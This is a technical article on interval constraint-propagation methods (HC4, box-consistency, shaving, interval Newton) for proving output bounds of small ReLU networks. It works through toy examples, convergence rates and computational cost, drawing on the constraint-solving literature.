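A positive output can only come from an equal input, so if $l_h > 0$ the neuron must be active and $z = h$. If $h$ can be zero, any negative $z$ remains possible and the lower bound on $z$ does not change. This rule is a special case of one for the maximum of two variables. Bordeaux and colleagues first list a simpler version that passes only upper bounds back to the arguments, and add that full consistency needs a further check. If the intervals of the maximum and one argument are disjoint, the maximum must equal the other argument. The proof for network A depends on this check, which lets the solver infer that a ReLU neuron is active when its output is positive.

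The forward sweep on a network is exactly IBP. If the output interval contains no forbidden value, the intersection at the root is empty and the proof is complete, so HC4 proves everything that IBP proves. Any further gain must come from propagating the negated property back to the inputs. Without that property, every input in the box would belong to a solution, because the network computes an output for every input, and no contractor could shrink the box. Tsao and Talbot criticise most existing bound-propagation methods for ignoring the negated property, though they cite two studies from 2022 and 2023 that used output constraints to tighten neuron bounds.

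After a backward sweep, a neuron's interval is only guaranteed to contain the values the neuron could take at a counterexample, whereas an IBP interval contains every value it takes on the input box.

Several fields arrived at this method separately. Mathematical programming calls it feasibility-based bound tightening (FBBT) and calls its two sweeps the "up" and "down" operators. Belotti and colleagues trace its rediscoveries back to the 1970s, first in artificial intelligence and later in constraint programming and optimisation. Frédéric Messine's 1997 doctoral thesis contains an algorithm equivalent to HC4, which Benhamou's group published two years later. Optimisation solvers run FBBT on every subproblem of their search because it takes so little computation. A related method, optimality-based bound tightening, minimises and maximises each variable over a linear relaxation of the constraints.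 It takes more computation, with two linear programs per variable, but can give a strictly smaller box.

### Network A, round by round

The first forward sweep repeats the IBP computation and gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ in $[0,2]$ and $y$ in $[0,4]$. The negated property then cuts the interval for $y$ to $[2.5, 4]$.

The solver also works backwards from the output. Since $h_1 = y - h_2$ lies in $[2.5,4] - [0,2] = [0.5,4]$, the interval for $h_1$ shrinks to $[0.5,2]$. The same holds for $h_2$. Both neurons must therefore be positive at any counterexample, so the ReLU rule puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ in $[0.5,2]$ too.

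The two affine equations remain. From $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ the solver gets $x_1 \ge 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and likewise $x_2 \ge -0.5$. It immediately uses these bounds in the equation for $z_2$. Since $x_1 = z_2 + x_2$, it gets $x_1 \ge 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, and since $x_2 = x_1 - z_2$, it gets $x_2 \le 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. After one round, any counterexample must lie in $[0,1]\times[-0.5,0.5]$, a quarter of the original square.

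| Round | $y$ after forward sweep | $y$ after cut at 2.5 | $h_1$ and $h_2$ after backward sweep | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[0,4]$ | $[2.5,4]$ | $[0.5,2]$ | $[0,1]$ | $[-0.5,0.5]$ |
| 2 | $[0,3]$ | $[2.5,3]$ | $[1,1.5]$ | $[1,1]$ | $[0,0]$ |
| 3 | $[2,2]$ | empty | | | |

The second round leaves only the point $(1,0)$. The network outputs 2 there, which is less than 2.5, so the third round removes that point and proves the property.

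Like IBP, HC4 stores only one interval per variable, but it proves a property of this network that IBP cannot. The use of intervals therefore doesn't fully explain IBP's failure here. HC4 rules out the two neurons both being large at once by working backward from each neuron to the inputs they share.

A person could complete the proof after the first backward sweep, which shows that both neurons are active at any counterexample, so $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. HC4 needs more sweeps because it never substitutes one equation into another. It treats the two occurrences of $x_2$ separately and shrinks the interval a little with each sweep.

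### Slow convergence

How much repetition this takes depends on how close the property is to being false. Replace 2.5 by a threshold $T > 2$ and write $\delta = T - 2$. As long as the box isn't empty, the calculation above gives after $k$ rounds

$$x_1 \in [-1 + 2k\delta,\; 1], \qquad x_2 \in [-1 + k\delta,\; 1 - k\delta].$$

Each round moves both ends of the interval for $x_2$ inwards by $\delta$, and the box becomes empty in round $\lfloor 1/\delta \rfloor + 1$. This takes 3 rounds for $T = 2.5$, 11 for $T = 2.1$, 101 for $T = 2.01$ and 1,001 for $T = 2.001$. HC4 can prove every true property of the form $y < T$ with $T>2$, but the number of rounds grows like $1/(T-2)$.

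Slicing the box and running IBP on each slice isn't much worse than HC4 on this network. With slices of width $w$ along $x_2$, IBP's bound is $2 + w$, so a proof needs more than $2/\delta$ slices. Both methods need work in proportion to $1/\delta$. HC4's advantage is that nobody has to specify slicing along $x_2$ rather than $x_1$.

At $T = 2$, HC4 returns the whole square without shrinking it, because either neuron can be zero if the other equals 2. Every point on the edge $x_1 = 1$ solves the system, so an ideal contractor would return that edge.

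Interval solvers have long had this problem, known as slow convergence. Bordeaux and colleagues give the contradictory constraints $x < y$ and $y < x$ on integers from 0 to $10^8$. Propagation removes one unit per iteration, so it needs $10^8$ iterations to reach the empty box. With real variables, the process may never end. Belotti and colleagues use the equations $ax_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 = ax_2$ on $[0,1]$ with $a > 1$, whose only solution is $(0,0)$. After $k$ rounds the intervals for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $[0, a^{-(2k-1)}]$ and $[0, a^{-2k}]$, so they never shrink to the solution. For $a = 1.01$, the upper bound on $x_2$ is still about 0.14 after 100 rounds.

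Convergence can be slow only if the graph linking variables to the constraints that contain them has a cycle. Network A has one because $x_1$ and $x_2$ both occur in the equations for $z_1$ and $z_2$. Any layer in which two neurons share two inputs also has one.

In practice, solvers stop when a round makes too little progress. For network A at $T = 2.001$, each round shortens each input interval by 0.002, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 would stop after one round, even though the next thousand rounds would complete the proof. Belotti and colleagues point out that progress does not always slow steadily, so a small improvement may come just before a large one.

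When all constraints are linear, a solver can avoid applying the forward and backward rules repeatedly. The repeated steps converge to the largest box that the rules leave unchanged. This condition is linear in the endpoints of the intervals, so a single linear program can find that box, provided it isn't empty. If the program has no solution, the constraints have no solution either. On a network, this method applies only after the solver has replaced each ReLU with linear constraints, using either the neuron's known state or a relaxation.

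For integer variables, Bordeaux and colleagues prove that deciding whether the limit is non-empty is NP-complete, even when every constraint is a linear inequality in two variables. If all coefficients are 1 or −1, a linear program can decide it. When they add constraints of the form $\max(x_i, x_j)$, which a ReLU needs, a polynomial-time method would also solve the Max-Atom problem, for which no such method was known in 2011. These results concern integers, so they don't carry over directly to a network's real-valued variables, but they suggest that maxima make it harder to find the limit without working through the rounds.

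### Network B, where nothing shrinks

A small change to network A defeats HC4. Network B computes

$$y = |x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|$$

on the same square, and the property is again $y < 2.5$. Each absolute value consists of two ReLUs, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, so the network has four hidden neurons and the output is their sum. The true range of $y = 2\max(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ is $[0,2]$, so the property is true.

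IBP computes $[0,2]$ for each of the four neurons and $[0,8]$ for the output. It adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ as if both could equal 2, although at least one is always zero.

HC4 cuts the output interval to $[2.5,8]$ and solves the sum for one neuron. The other three can contribute up to 6, so the neuron's output must be at least $2.5 - 6 = -3.5$. A ReLU output is never negative, so this bound doesn't restrict it. No neuron is forced to be active, so the ReLU rule can't tighten any bounds and the input box doesn't shrink. Further rounds repeat the same calculation. The system is hull consistent even though it has no solution.

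The difference between the two networks follows from one inequality. Let $U$ be IBP's upper bound on a sum of neurons, $T$ the threshold that a counterexample must reach, and $u_i$ the upper bound on neuron $i$. The backward rule gives

$$h_i \;\ge\; T - (U - u_i) \;=\; u_i - (U - T).$$

The difference $U - T$ is the amount by which IBP missed the proof. HC4 forces neuron $i$ to be active only if this difference is smaller than the neuron's largest contribution. In network A, the difference is 1.5 and each neuron contributes up to 2, which leaves a lower bound of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. In network B, the difference is 5.5 and each neuron still contributes at most 2, so HC4 doesn't force any of them to be active.

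HC4 affects network B only when $T$ is above 6. All four neurons must then be positive, which would require $x_1 + x_2$ to be both positive and negative, so HC4 empties the box in one round. HC4 therefore proves $y < T$ for $T$ above 6, while IBP proves it only for $T$ above 8. The statement is true for every $T$ above 2.

This condition is hard to meet in wide networks. Szász and Bánhelyi's network with layers of 1,024 neurons had an average output width of about 1,089 under plain intervals. If the last hidden layer's neurons contributed equally to this width, each would account for roughly 1, so IBP would have to come within about 1 of a proof before HC4 could restrict any of them. Real contributions are uneven, and HC4 could restrict neurons with larger contributions when IBP is further from a proof. But the looser IBP's bounds are, the less HC4 can improve them.

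Treating the absolute value as a single operation would not let the solver shrink network B's box. IBP's output range would shrink to $[0,4]$, and the backward sweep would find $|x_1+x_2| \ge 0.5$. This excludes the values between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, but an interval cannot have a gap, so the solver must keep $[-2,2]$. *Constraint propagation on quadratic constraints* (Domes and Neumaier, 2008) describes the same loss for quadratic inequalities. To make progress on such a network, a solver must split the query into cases, as interval solvers do whenever propagation stalls.

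### The cost of elementary constraints

The first interval solvers could project only constraints with a single operation, such as $x + y = z$. They split every longer formula into such constraints and added a new variable for each intermediate result. HC3, the original method for these constraints, processes them in arbitrary order. HC4 applies the same projections but follows the formula's tree, once up and once down.

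Goualard and Granvilliers compare how much work HC3 and HC4 do in *Directional Consistency for Continuous Numerical Constraints*. For a single formula of $p$ operations in which each variable occurs once, HC4's two sweeps make all the pieces hull consistent. They take on the order of $p$ projections, while HC3 may need on the order of $p^2$. For a whole system of constraints, HC4's worst case is greater than HC3's by a factor of about the number of variables. In the experiments, however, HC4 was faster on all four benchmark families. It was up to 1,000 times faster on one of them, a discretised integral equation whose constraints become longer as the problem grows. Goualard and Granvilliers suggest that HC3 spreads each new bound through many small constraints, where it gets lost before the solver can use it within the original formula.

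An affine layer is a long formula of this kind. A neuron that reads a 784-pixel image has 784 multiplications and as many additions, so a layer of 100 such neurons turns into about 157,000 elementary constraints instead of 100 equations. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, does break its constraints into pieces with at most three variables because this form suits graphics processors. They name the resulting growth as one of its two main bottlenecks and plan to look for other ways to decompose affine functions. (The other suspected bottleneck is the imprecision of the intervals.)

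Breaking up a weighted sum takes extra time but loses no precision, because each variable occurs only once. When a variable occurs repeatedly, breaking up the formula also loses precision. Domes and Neumaier consider the constraint $x^2 - 2x \le 8$ with $x$ in $[-7,5]$. They solve the whole quadratic exactly, as one operation, and obtain $[-2,4]$. HC4 treats $x^2$ and $2x$ as separate terms, and its intervals approach $[-4,4]$. The point $-4$ survives because HC4 allows $x^2$ to be 0 while $2x$ is $-8$. Rewriting a formula so that each variable occurs once avoids this loss. When Goualard and Granvilliers did so for another of their benchmarks, a quadratic system, the solving time fell by a factor of more than 500. Networks can rarely be rewritten this way, because the ReLUs separate the occurrences of each input.

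Expressions that several constraints share cause a similar loss. Vu, Schichl and Sam-Haroud, in *Interval Propagation and Search on Directed Acyclic Graphs for Numerical Constraint Solving*, give an example with two constraints that both contain the product $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ lie in $[1,16]$. One of them is

$$\sqrt{x} + 2\sqrt{xy} + 2\sqrt{y} \le 7 .$$

Since $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{y}$ are at least 1, this implies $xy \le 4$, so $x \le 4$ and $y \le 4$. If each constraint has its own tree, only the bounds on $x$ and $y$ reach the other constraint, and they allow $xy$ to be as large as 16. A directed acyclic graph stores each shared expression as a single node with its own interval, so the bound $xy \le 4$ applies to both constraints.

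Vu and colleagues also save time by recomputing only the nodes that are likely to change, instead of the whole graph. They report speed-ups of one to two orders of magnitude or more over earlier propagation methods, with boxes of roughly the same quality.

A neural network is already such a graph, because each neuron feeds many neurons in the next layer. As a tree, it would contain a separate copy of an input for every path from that input to the output. Tsao and Talbot's encoding avoids the copies by giving each neuron its own variable, so a bound derived through one neuron of the next layer is available to all the others. But the encoding still splits the network at every neuron, and a solver that processes only one equation at a time can't account for the four neurons of network B all depending on the same two inputs.

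## What does box-consistency add when the whole network is one constraint?

Instead of handling a network's equations one at a time, as HC4 does, a solver can substitute them into one another until only the inputs remain. For network B this leaves one constraint:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\;\ge\;2.5 .$$

Any query with a single output inequality can be written as one constraint on the whole network. Kern and colleagues express such a query as maximising a weighted sum of outputs over the input box. The negated property is then $f(x_1,\dots,x_n) \ge T$, where $f$ is the whole network including that sum.

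Box-consistency is a condition designed for long constraints in which variables repeat. *CLP (Intervals) Revisited* (Benhamou, McAllester and Van Hentenryck, 1994) introduced it together with Newton, a programming language that handles complex constraints whole, whereas the earlier language CLP(BNR) broke them into primitive constraints. In the paper's experiments, Newton outperformed existing languages by an order of magnitude.

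### Definition and narrowing algorithm

Let $F$ be an interval extension of $f$, which means that $F(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ contains every value of $f$ on the box, and write $\overline{F}$ for its upper end. Let $X_i = [l_i, u_i]$, let $l_i^+$ be the next number above $l_i$ that the computer can store, and let $u_i^-$ be the next one below $u_i$. The constraint $f \ge T$ is box-consistent for $x_i$ if

$$\overline{F}(X_1,\dots,[l_i,\,l_i^+],\dots,X_n) \ge T \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{F}(X_1,\dots,[u_i^-,\,u_i],\dots,X_n) \ge T .$$

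All variables except $x_i$ keep their full intervals. The constraint is box-consistent if the condition on $x_i$ holds for every variable. The usual definition concerns an equation $f = 0$ and checks whether the interval for each slice contains 0. *Filtering Numerical CSPs Using Well-Constrained Subsystems* (Araya, Trombettoni and Neveu, 2009) notes that this definition extends directly to inequalities, and that solvers use a chosen precision instead of the gap between two stored numbers.

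If a slice fails the test, it contains no counterexample and the solver can discard it. A slice that passes may still contain none, because $\overline{F}$ may be too high.

The solver narrows the lower end of $X_i$ as follows:

1. Compute $\overline{F}$ with $x_i$ in its whole current interval. If the result is below $T$, discard the interval.
2. Otherwise, test the thin slice at the lower end. If it passes, keep the lower bound and stop.
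3. If the slice fails, cut the interval in half and apply the procedure to the lower half.
4. If the lower half disappears completely, continue with the upper half.

The solver narrows the upper end with a mirror image of this procedure, then moves to the next variable and repeats the cycle until no interval changes. *Contraintes sur les Domaines Continus* (Rueher, 2007) gives a version that adds an interval Newton step before each cut, which can make many of the cuts unnecessary when derivatives are available.

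### One constraint, the same bounds

Writing the network as one constraint does not tighten the bounds by itself. The natural interval extension of the whole formula is exactly IBP.

The natural interval extension of the whole network's formula gives the same output interval as IBP. The formula can be written as a tree in which a neuron has one copy for every path from it to the output. The natural interval extension evaluates every copy from the same input intervals with the same operations, so all copies of a first-layer neuron get the interval that IBP computes. The same then holds for each later layer in turn, because its operations have the same intervals as operands. The only difference is that IBP computes each neuron's interval once, while a literal evaluation of the tree would compute it once per copy.

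*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) likewise defines a network's interval bounds by composing its layers' bounding rules. The solver performs the same interval operations when we substitute the layers into one another and write the network as a single expression.

Any gain over IBP must therefore come from the thin slices. When $x_i$ is confined to almost a single value, all its occurrences in the formula must take that value together, so the dependency problem disappears for $x_i$. It remains for every other variable. Let $U_i$ be the highest IBP bound over all single values of $x_i$:

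$$U_i = \max_{a \in X_i}\; \overline{F}(X_1,\dots,[a,a],\dots,X_n).$$

With thin enough slices, narrowing $x_i$ empties the box exactly when $U_i < T$.

### Networks A and B, slice by slice

In network A, $x_1$ has a positive weight in both neurons. On a slice with $x_1 \le b$ and $x_2$ in $[-1,1]$, each neuron is at most $b+1$, so the bound on $y$ is $2(b+1)$. This is below 2.5 when $b < 0.25$, so the solver discards values of $x_1$ below 0.25 and keeps $[0.25, 1]$. At the upper end, $x_1 = 1$ gives a bound of 4, so the solver removes nothing there.

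The other input has weights of opposite sign, and slicing it is much more effective. On a slice of width $w$, the bound on $y$ is $2 + w$ wherever the slice lies, as calculated earlier. Any $w$ below 0.5 makes the bound smaller than 2.5, so the solver discards every slice, which leaves the box empty and proves the property. Narrowing $x_1$ did not contribute to the proof, because the bound uses only the upper end of $x_1$'s range.

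In network B, both inputs occur with both signs. With $x_1$ fixed at $a$ and $x_2$ anywhere in $[-1,1]$, the four neurons are at most $1+a$, $1-a$, $1+a$ and $1-a$, which add up to 4 for every $a$. Slices of $x_2$ give the same result by symmetry. Since 4 exceeds 2.5, box-consistency cannot rule out any slice, and neither interval shrinks. Fixing $x_1$ removes its share of the dependency problem and halves IBP's bound from 8 to 4, but the share from $x_2$ remains.

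Treating each absolute value as one operation doesn't let box-consistency narrow the interval for $x_1$. The bound on the slice $x_1 = a$ becomes $2(1+|a|)$, which is below 2.5 only when $|a| < 0.25$, so it rules out only slices in the middle of the interval. Box-consistency works inwards from the ends, where the bound is 4, and so it can't remove anything.

### The ordering theorem and its conditions

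Collavizza, Delobel and Rueher (1999), in *Comparing Partial Consistencies*, established how box-consistency relates to hull consistency. Rueher's course notes give the result and its proof. For the same starting box,

$$\text{hull}(P) \;\subseteq\; \text{box}(P) \;\subseteq\; \text{hull}(P_{\text{dec}}),$$

where $P$ is the original system, $P_{\text{dec}}$ is the system after decomposition into elementary constraints, and each term is the box that remains when the solver has achieved the consistency in question. Hull consistency of the original constraints is thus at least as tight as box-consistency, which is at least as tight as hull consistency of the decomposed system.

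Both inclusions can be strict. Rueher takes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 = 0$ with $x_1$ in $[-1,1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0,1]$. Only $x_2 = 0$ solves the equation, so hull consistency reduces the second interval to that point. Box-consistency leaves it unchanged because it lets the two occurrences of $x_1$ take different values, and then $x_2 = 1$ can also satisfy the equation. For the second inclusion he takes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 - x_1 = 0$ with $x_2$ in $[0.5,1]$. Hull consistency of the decomposed system discards nothing, but box-consistency narrows $x_1$ to $[0.5,1]$. It discards $x_1 = -1$, for example, because the left-hand side there lies in $[1.5, 2]$, which excludes 0.

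If no variable occurs more than once in any constraint, hull-consistency and box-consistency of the original system are the same. The second inclusion requires box-consistency to use the natural interval extension. Its proof assumes a decomposition that gives every repeated occurrence of a variable a new name and adds equations linking the names.

*A Note on Partial Consistencies over Continuous Domains* (Collavizza, Delobel and Rueher, 1998), an earlier paper by the same researchers, concludes that hull consistency algorithms prune less than box-consistency. This does not contradict the first inclusion, because the algorithms generally have to decompose the constraints first and so achieve hull consistency only for the decomposed system. For a whole network, hull consistency of the original constraint is impractical. It would empty the box whenever no counterexample exists, so achieving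 it is at least as hard as answering the query.

Box-consistency on the whole network can prove more than HC4. On network B, it proves $y < T$ for $T$ above 4, while HC4 does so only for $T$ above 6. But HC4 can be the stronger method with Tsao and Talbot's encoding, which gives each neuron one variable that all later neurons share. The theorem suggests that box-consistency should always do at least as well as HC4, but its decomposition does not share variables this way.

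A network with $n$ inputs in $[0,1]$ shows how. Its first hidden layer has one neuron, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac1n(x_1 + \dots + x_n)\big)$, and its output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-h).$$

Since $h$ lies in $[0,1]$, $y$ is always 1. Suppose the property is $y < 1.5$. HC4 starts with both terms in $[0,1]$ and derives from $y \ge 1.5$ that each is at least 0.5. The first term then gives $h \ge 0.5$ and the second gives $h \le 0.5$, so $h = 0.5$ and the next forward sweep gives $y = 1$. HC4 therefore proves the property in two rounds, for any number of inputs.

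Box-consistency on the whole formula can only fix one input at a time. With $x_i = a$, the first term is at most $(n-1+a)/n$ and the second at most $1 - a/n$, so the upper bound on $y$ is $2 - 1/n$. This is 1.99 for 100 inputs, and no slice $x_i = a$ fails the consistency test. Substituting the neuron away removes the only variable on which the two terms conflict, so a single constraint for the whole network can be worse than the list of small ones.

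A solver can use both, since contractors can run in any order. According to Goualard and Granvilliers, the researchers who introduced HC4 found that it outperformed solvers based on box-consistency on some large problems, and recommended using it to speed up box-consistency on difficult ones.

### Shaving

A solver can test a slice with a stronger method than a single interval evaluation. Shaving, or 3B-consistency, confines a variable to a thin slice at one end of its interval and runs hull consistency on the whole decomposed system. If some interval becomes empty, the solver discards the slice. Rueher illustrates this with $x - y = 0$ and $x + y = 100$ on $[0,100]$. Hull consistency alone leaves both intervals unchanged, while shaving narrows them toward the only solution, $x = y = 50$.

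His algorithm first tries to refute half of the interval. If that fails, it tries a smaller piece at the same end, and it stops when the piece is smaller than a chosen width.

Rueher states that shaving on the decomposed system is at least as tight as box-consistency on the original system. For networks, this holds even when neurons are shared variables, provided both methods test the same slices. HC4's first forward sweep is an IBP pass, so HC4 refutes every slice that an IBP test refutes.

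Shaving proves the property for network B, where both HC4 and box-consistency fail. On the slice $x_1 = 1$, the four neurons have upper bounds of 2, 0, 2 and 0, so their sum is at most 4. For the sum to reach 2.5, each of the two neurons that can be positive must be at least 0.5, which confines $x_2$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The sum is then at most 3, so both neurons must be at least 1, which forces $x_2 = 0$. There $y = 2$, which is below 2.5, so the slice contains no counterexample.

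The same reasoning removes every slice with $|x_1| > 0.5$. At $x_1 = 0.6$, for example, the neurons' upper bounds are 1.6, 0.4, 1.6 and 0.4. The two neurons with bound 1.6 must each be at least 0.1, so $x_2$ again lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The other two are then zero, and the sum is at most 2.2. At $x_1 = 0.5$, HC4 no longer forces any neuron to be positive, so shaving stops there.

With $x_1$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the solver next checks slices of $x_2$. At $x_2 = 0$ each neuron is at most 0.5 and the sum is at most 2, so the slice fails immediately. At $x_2 = 1$ the sum can be 3, but HC4 narrows $x_1$ to 0 and finds $y = 2$, so this slice fails too. All slices in between also fail, so the box is empty.

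| Method | Network A: proves $y<T$ for $T$ above | Network B: proves $y<T$ for $T$ above |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | 8 |
| HC4 | 2 | 6 |
| Box-consistency | 2 | 4 |
| Shaving with HC4 | 2 | 2 |
| True maximum of $y$ | 2 | 2 |

The entries for box-consistency and shaving assume that the slices can be as thin as necessary. When shaving is applied to network B, the first pass over $x_1$ reduces its range to $[-(1-\delta),\, 1-\delta]$, where $\delta = T - 2$. The next pass reduces the range of $x_2$ to $[-(1-4\delta),\, 1-4\delta]$, and the one after that reduces the range of $x_1$ to $[-(1-13\delta),\, 1-13\delta]$. The amount removed roughly triples each time, so few passes are needed even when the property is close to false, although the slices must then be thinner.

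Two inputs make this unusually easy. Once $x_1$ is fixed, network B has only one free input, and HC4 can deal with that one.

### Why the number of inputs matters

When a network has many inputs, fixing one leaves nearly all of the dependency problem. Confining $x_i$ to a slice of its interval lowers IBP's upper bound by at most $c_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the interval's width and $c_i$ is the entry for input $i$ in the row vector $|W_L| \cdots |W_1|$. This entry is the product of the absolute weights along each path from that input to the output, summed over all paths. The bound holds because affine layers multiply any change in an interval's endpoints by at most the absolute weights, and ReLUs never enlarge it.

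If every ReLU stays active, the width of the IBP output interval is exactly $\sum_i c_i w_i$. When all $n$ inputs contribute equally, restricting one input to a slice can lower the upper bound by at most $1/n$ of that width. For an image with 784 perturbed pixels, this is about 0.13%, so box-consistency can rule out a slice only if the IBP bound misses a proof by no more than that amount. For a network with five sensor inputs, the figure is 20%, which gives box-consistency a realistic chance of shrinking the input box.

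The averaging network above follows this pattern, with a bound of $2 - 1/n$ on every slice. The bound falls from 2 to 1.8 with five inputs, but only to 1.9987 with 784.

Araya and colleagues describe the same difficulty for general equations, using two examples that differ only in one coefficient. Both variables range over $[-1,1]$. In $0.001y + x^2 - 1 = 0$, the interval for $y$ hardly affects the equation, so $x$ can be narrowed to a very small interval after one bisection. In $y + x^2 - 1 = 0$, $y$ matters as much as $x$, and $x$ keeps a large interval. They measure each variable's influence as the equation's slope with respect to that variable times the width of the variable's interval, and expect good results when the variables held at their intervals have little influence.

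Only inputs whose intervals have nonzero width count as variables, so a query that perturbs a patch of nine pixels has nine variables, however large the image is. Inputs also contribute unevenly in trained networks, so one influential input among many may still be worth slicing. The product $c_i w_i$ is a simple way to find it, but it is only an upper limit on the input's contribution, because ReLUs that are inactive on the box block some of the paths.

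### Cost, and comparison with splitting one input

Each slice test is one IBP evaluation of the network. A sweep that shrinks nothing needs two tests per input, one for each end, or 10 evaluations for five inputs and 1,568 for 784 pixels. An HC4 sweep passes through the network once in each direction, whatever the number of inputs.

When an interval does shrink, the solver has to locate its new end. Araya and colleagues report that reaching full precision generally takes 20 to 60 halvings of an interval. Each halving needs at least one evaluation, so locating both ends for one variable takes at least 40 to 120 evaluations, and a sweep over all 784 pixels takes at least 31,000 to 94,000. A verifier doesn't need full precision, and five halvings locate an end to within 1/32 of the interval's width, which reduces the sweep to roughly 8,000 evaluations or more.

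The tests of different inputs at a given box don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run many at once. Each test can also take less computation, because a slice changes only one input and the solver can update the first layer instead of recomputing it. In a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, the first layer contains 78,400 of the 89,400 weights. An update uses only 100 of the first layer's weights, so a test takes about an eighth as many multiplications as recomputing the whole network.

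These estimates assume that the search for an endpoint goes straight to it, but the search may have to visit the whole interval. For $x_2$ in network A, the procedure needs 22 evaluations to empty the box at $T = 2.5$ (15 on intervals and 7 on thin end slices) and 766 at $T = 2.01$. HC4 proves the same two properties in 3 rounds and 101 rounds, respectively. Shaving takes longer per slice than box-consistency because each test may run many rounds of HC4.

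Splitting $x_2$ into equal parts and running IBP on each also proves the property for network A, with five parts at $T = 2.5$. Whenever box-consistency empties a box by narrowing one variable, splitting that variable finely enough also rules out the whole box, because both methods apply the same test to the same kind of slice. The methods differ when some slices cannot be ruled out. Box-consistency works inward from each end, stops at the first slice it cannot rule out, and returns a single interval, so it does little work on an input that it cannot narrow. Splitting tests every part, but it can discard parts in the middle. On the version of network B with absolute values as single operations, splitting would leave two separate pieces, $[-1,-0.25]$ and $[0.25,1]$.

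Splitting can also divide each part along a second input, which eventually removes the dependency problem for all inputs. Box-consistency puts the full interval of $x_1$ back before it slices $x_2$, so repeating it on network B changes nothing. Its advantage is that it keeps one box, whereas splitting multiplies the number of parts with every input it divides.

A brief search found no published use of box-consistency on neural networks, so the evidence for its value there is limited to derivations and small examples like these. Van Hentenryck, McAllester and Kapur (1997) point out in *Solving Polynomial Systems Using a Branch and Prune Approach* that box-consistency takes the interval extension as a parameter. A verifier could therefore replace IBP in the slice test with any sound bound on the whole network, including the tighter ones that linear methods compute.

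## What can interval Newton do for a neural network?

Interval Newton is a contractor that uses interval enclosures of derivatives to shrink a box around the solutions of equations. On smooth equations, it can converge much faster than HC4 and box-consistency, which evaluate a network's formulas without differentiating them. It rarely applies to a network directly, because a robustness query doesn't have the required form and ReLUs are not smooth. But some of its parts can still be used, and they give tighter upper bounds on networks A and B than IBP does.

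### One equation in one unknown

Suppose $f(x)=0$ has a root $x^*$ in the interval $X$, and choose a point $x_0$ in $X$, usually the midpoint. By the mean value theorem, $0 = f(x_0) + f'(\xi)(x^*-x_0)$ for some $\xi$ in $X$. The point $\xi$ is unknown, but a solver can compute an interval $f'(X)$ that contains every value of the derivative on $X$. Solving for $x^*$ gives the interval Newton step:

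$$N(X) = x_0 - \frac{f(x_0)}{f'(X)}, \qquad X \leftarrow X \cap N(X).$$

The step keeps every root in $X$. If $X \cap N(X)$ is empty, $X$ contains no root, and if $N(X)$ lies strictly inside $X$, then $X$ contains exactly one.

For $f(x) = x^2-2$ on $[1,2]$, the midpoint is 1.5, $f(1.5) = 0.25$ and the derivative lies in $[2,4]$. The step gives $1.5 - 0.25/[2,4] = [1.375, 1.4375]$. The width falls from 1 to 0.0625, then to about 0.0004, then to less than $10^{-8}$. Near a root, each step roughly squares the width, which is called quadratic convergence.

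If $f'(X)$ contains zero, the division can produce two separate pieces. The solver can keep both or bisect $X$ and continue on each half.

Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this method on a ReLU network whose state changes continuously over time. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each neuron's value is a sum of exponentials, which is smooth. To simulate the network, they need the first time any neuron crosses zero. An ordinary root-finder might return a later crossing, so they run interval Newton and examine the earliest remaining piece of the time interval first. Each search stays within one linear region, so the derivatives never have to cover a ReLU's kink.

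Newton steps can also speed up box-consistency's narrowing procedure, as in Rueher's version. For a network constraint $f \ge T$, let $a$ be the lower end of $x_i$'s interval, $u$ an upper bound on $f$ over the slice $x_i = a$, and $d$ an upper bound on the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ over the whole box. Moving a distance $t$ inwards raises $f$ to at most $u + dt$. If $u < T$ and $d > 0$, every counterexample therefore satisfies

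$$x_i \ge a + \frac{T-u}{d}.$$

If $u < T$ and $d \le 0$, the box contains no counterexample, so the solver can remove a whole piece of the interval at once instead of repeatedly halving the interval to find where that piece ends.

### Several equations and preconditioning

*A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) distinguishes interval Newton methods, which work on a whole system, from consistency techniques, which work on one equation at a time. Two linear equations show how much this matters:

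$$x_1 + x_2 = 0, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = 0, \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1,1].$$

The only solution is $(0,0)$, but every endpoint satisfies each equation taken alone, so hull consistency and box-consistency remove nothing.

Half the sum of the equations is $x_1 = 0$, and half their difference is $x_2 = 0$. These combinations have the same solution as the original pair, and each contains only one variable. Preconditioning produces such combinations by multiplying the system by a matrix.

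For a general system $f(x)=0$ with $n$ equations and $n$ unknowns, the solver encloses all the partial derivatives over the box in an interval matrix $[A]$, the interval Jacobian. With $m$ as the box's midpoint, every solution satisfies $A(x-m) = -f(m)$ for some matrix $A$ in $[A]$. Araya, Trombettoni and Neveu (2012), in *A Contractor Based on Convex Interval Taylor*, describe the standard iteration:

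1. Compute $[A]$ and $b = -f(m)$.
2. Let $P$ be the inverse of the midpoint matrix of $[A]$.
3. Compute $[A'] = P[A]$ and $b' = Pb$.
4. Enclose the solutions of $[A'](x-m) = b'$ and intersect the result with the box.

One way to carry out the last step is interval Gauss–Seidel, which solves row $i$ for $x_i$:

$$X_i \leftarrow X_i \cap \Big(m_i + \frac{1}{A'_{ii}}\Big(b'_i - \sum_{j\neq i} A'_{ij}(X_j - m_j)\Big)\Big).$$

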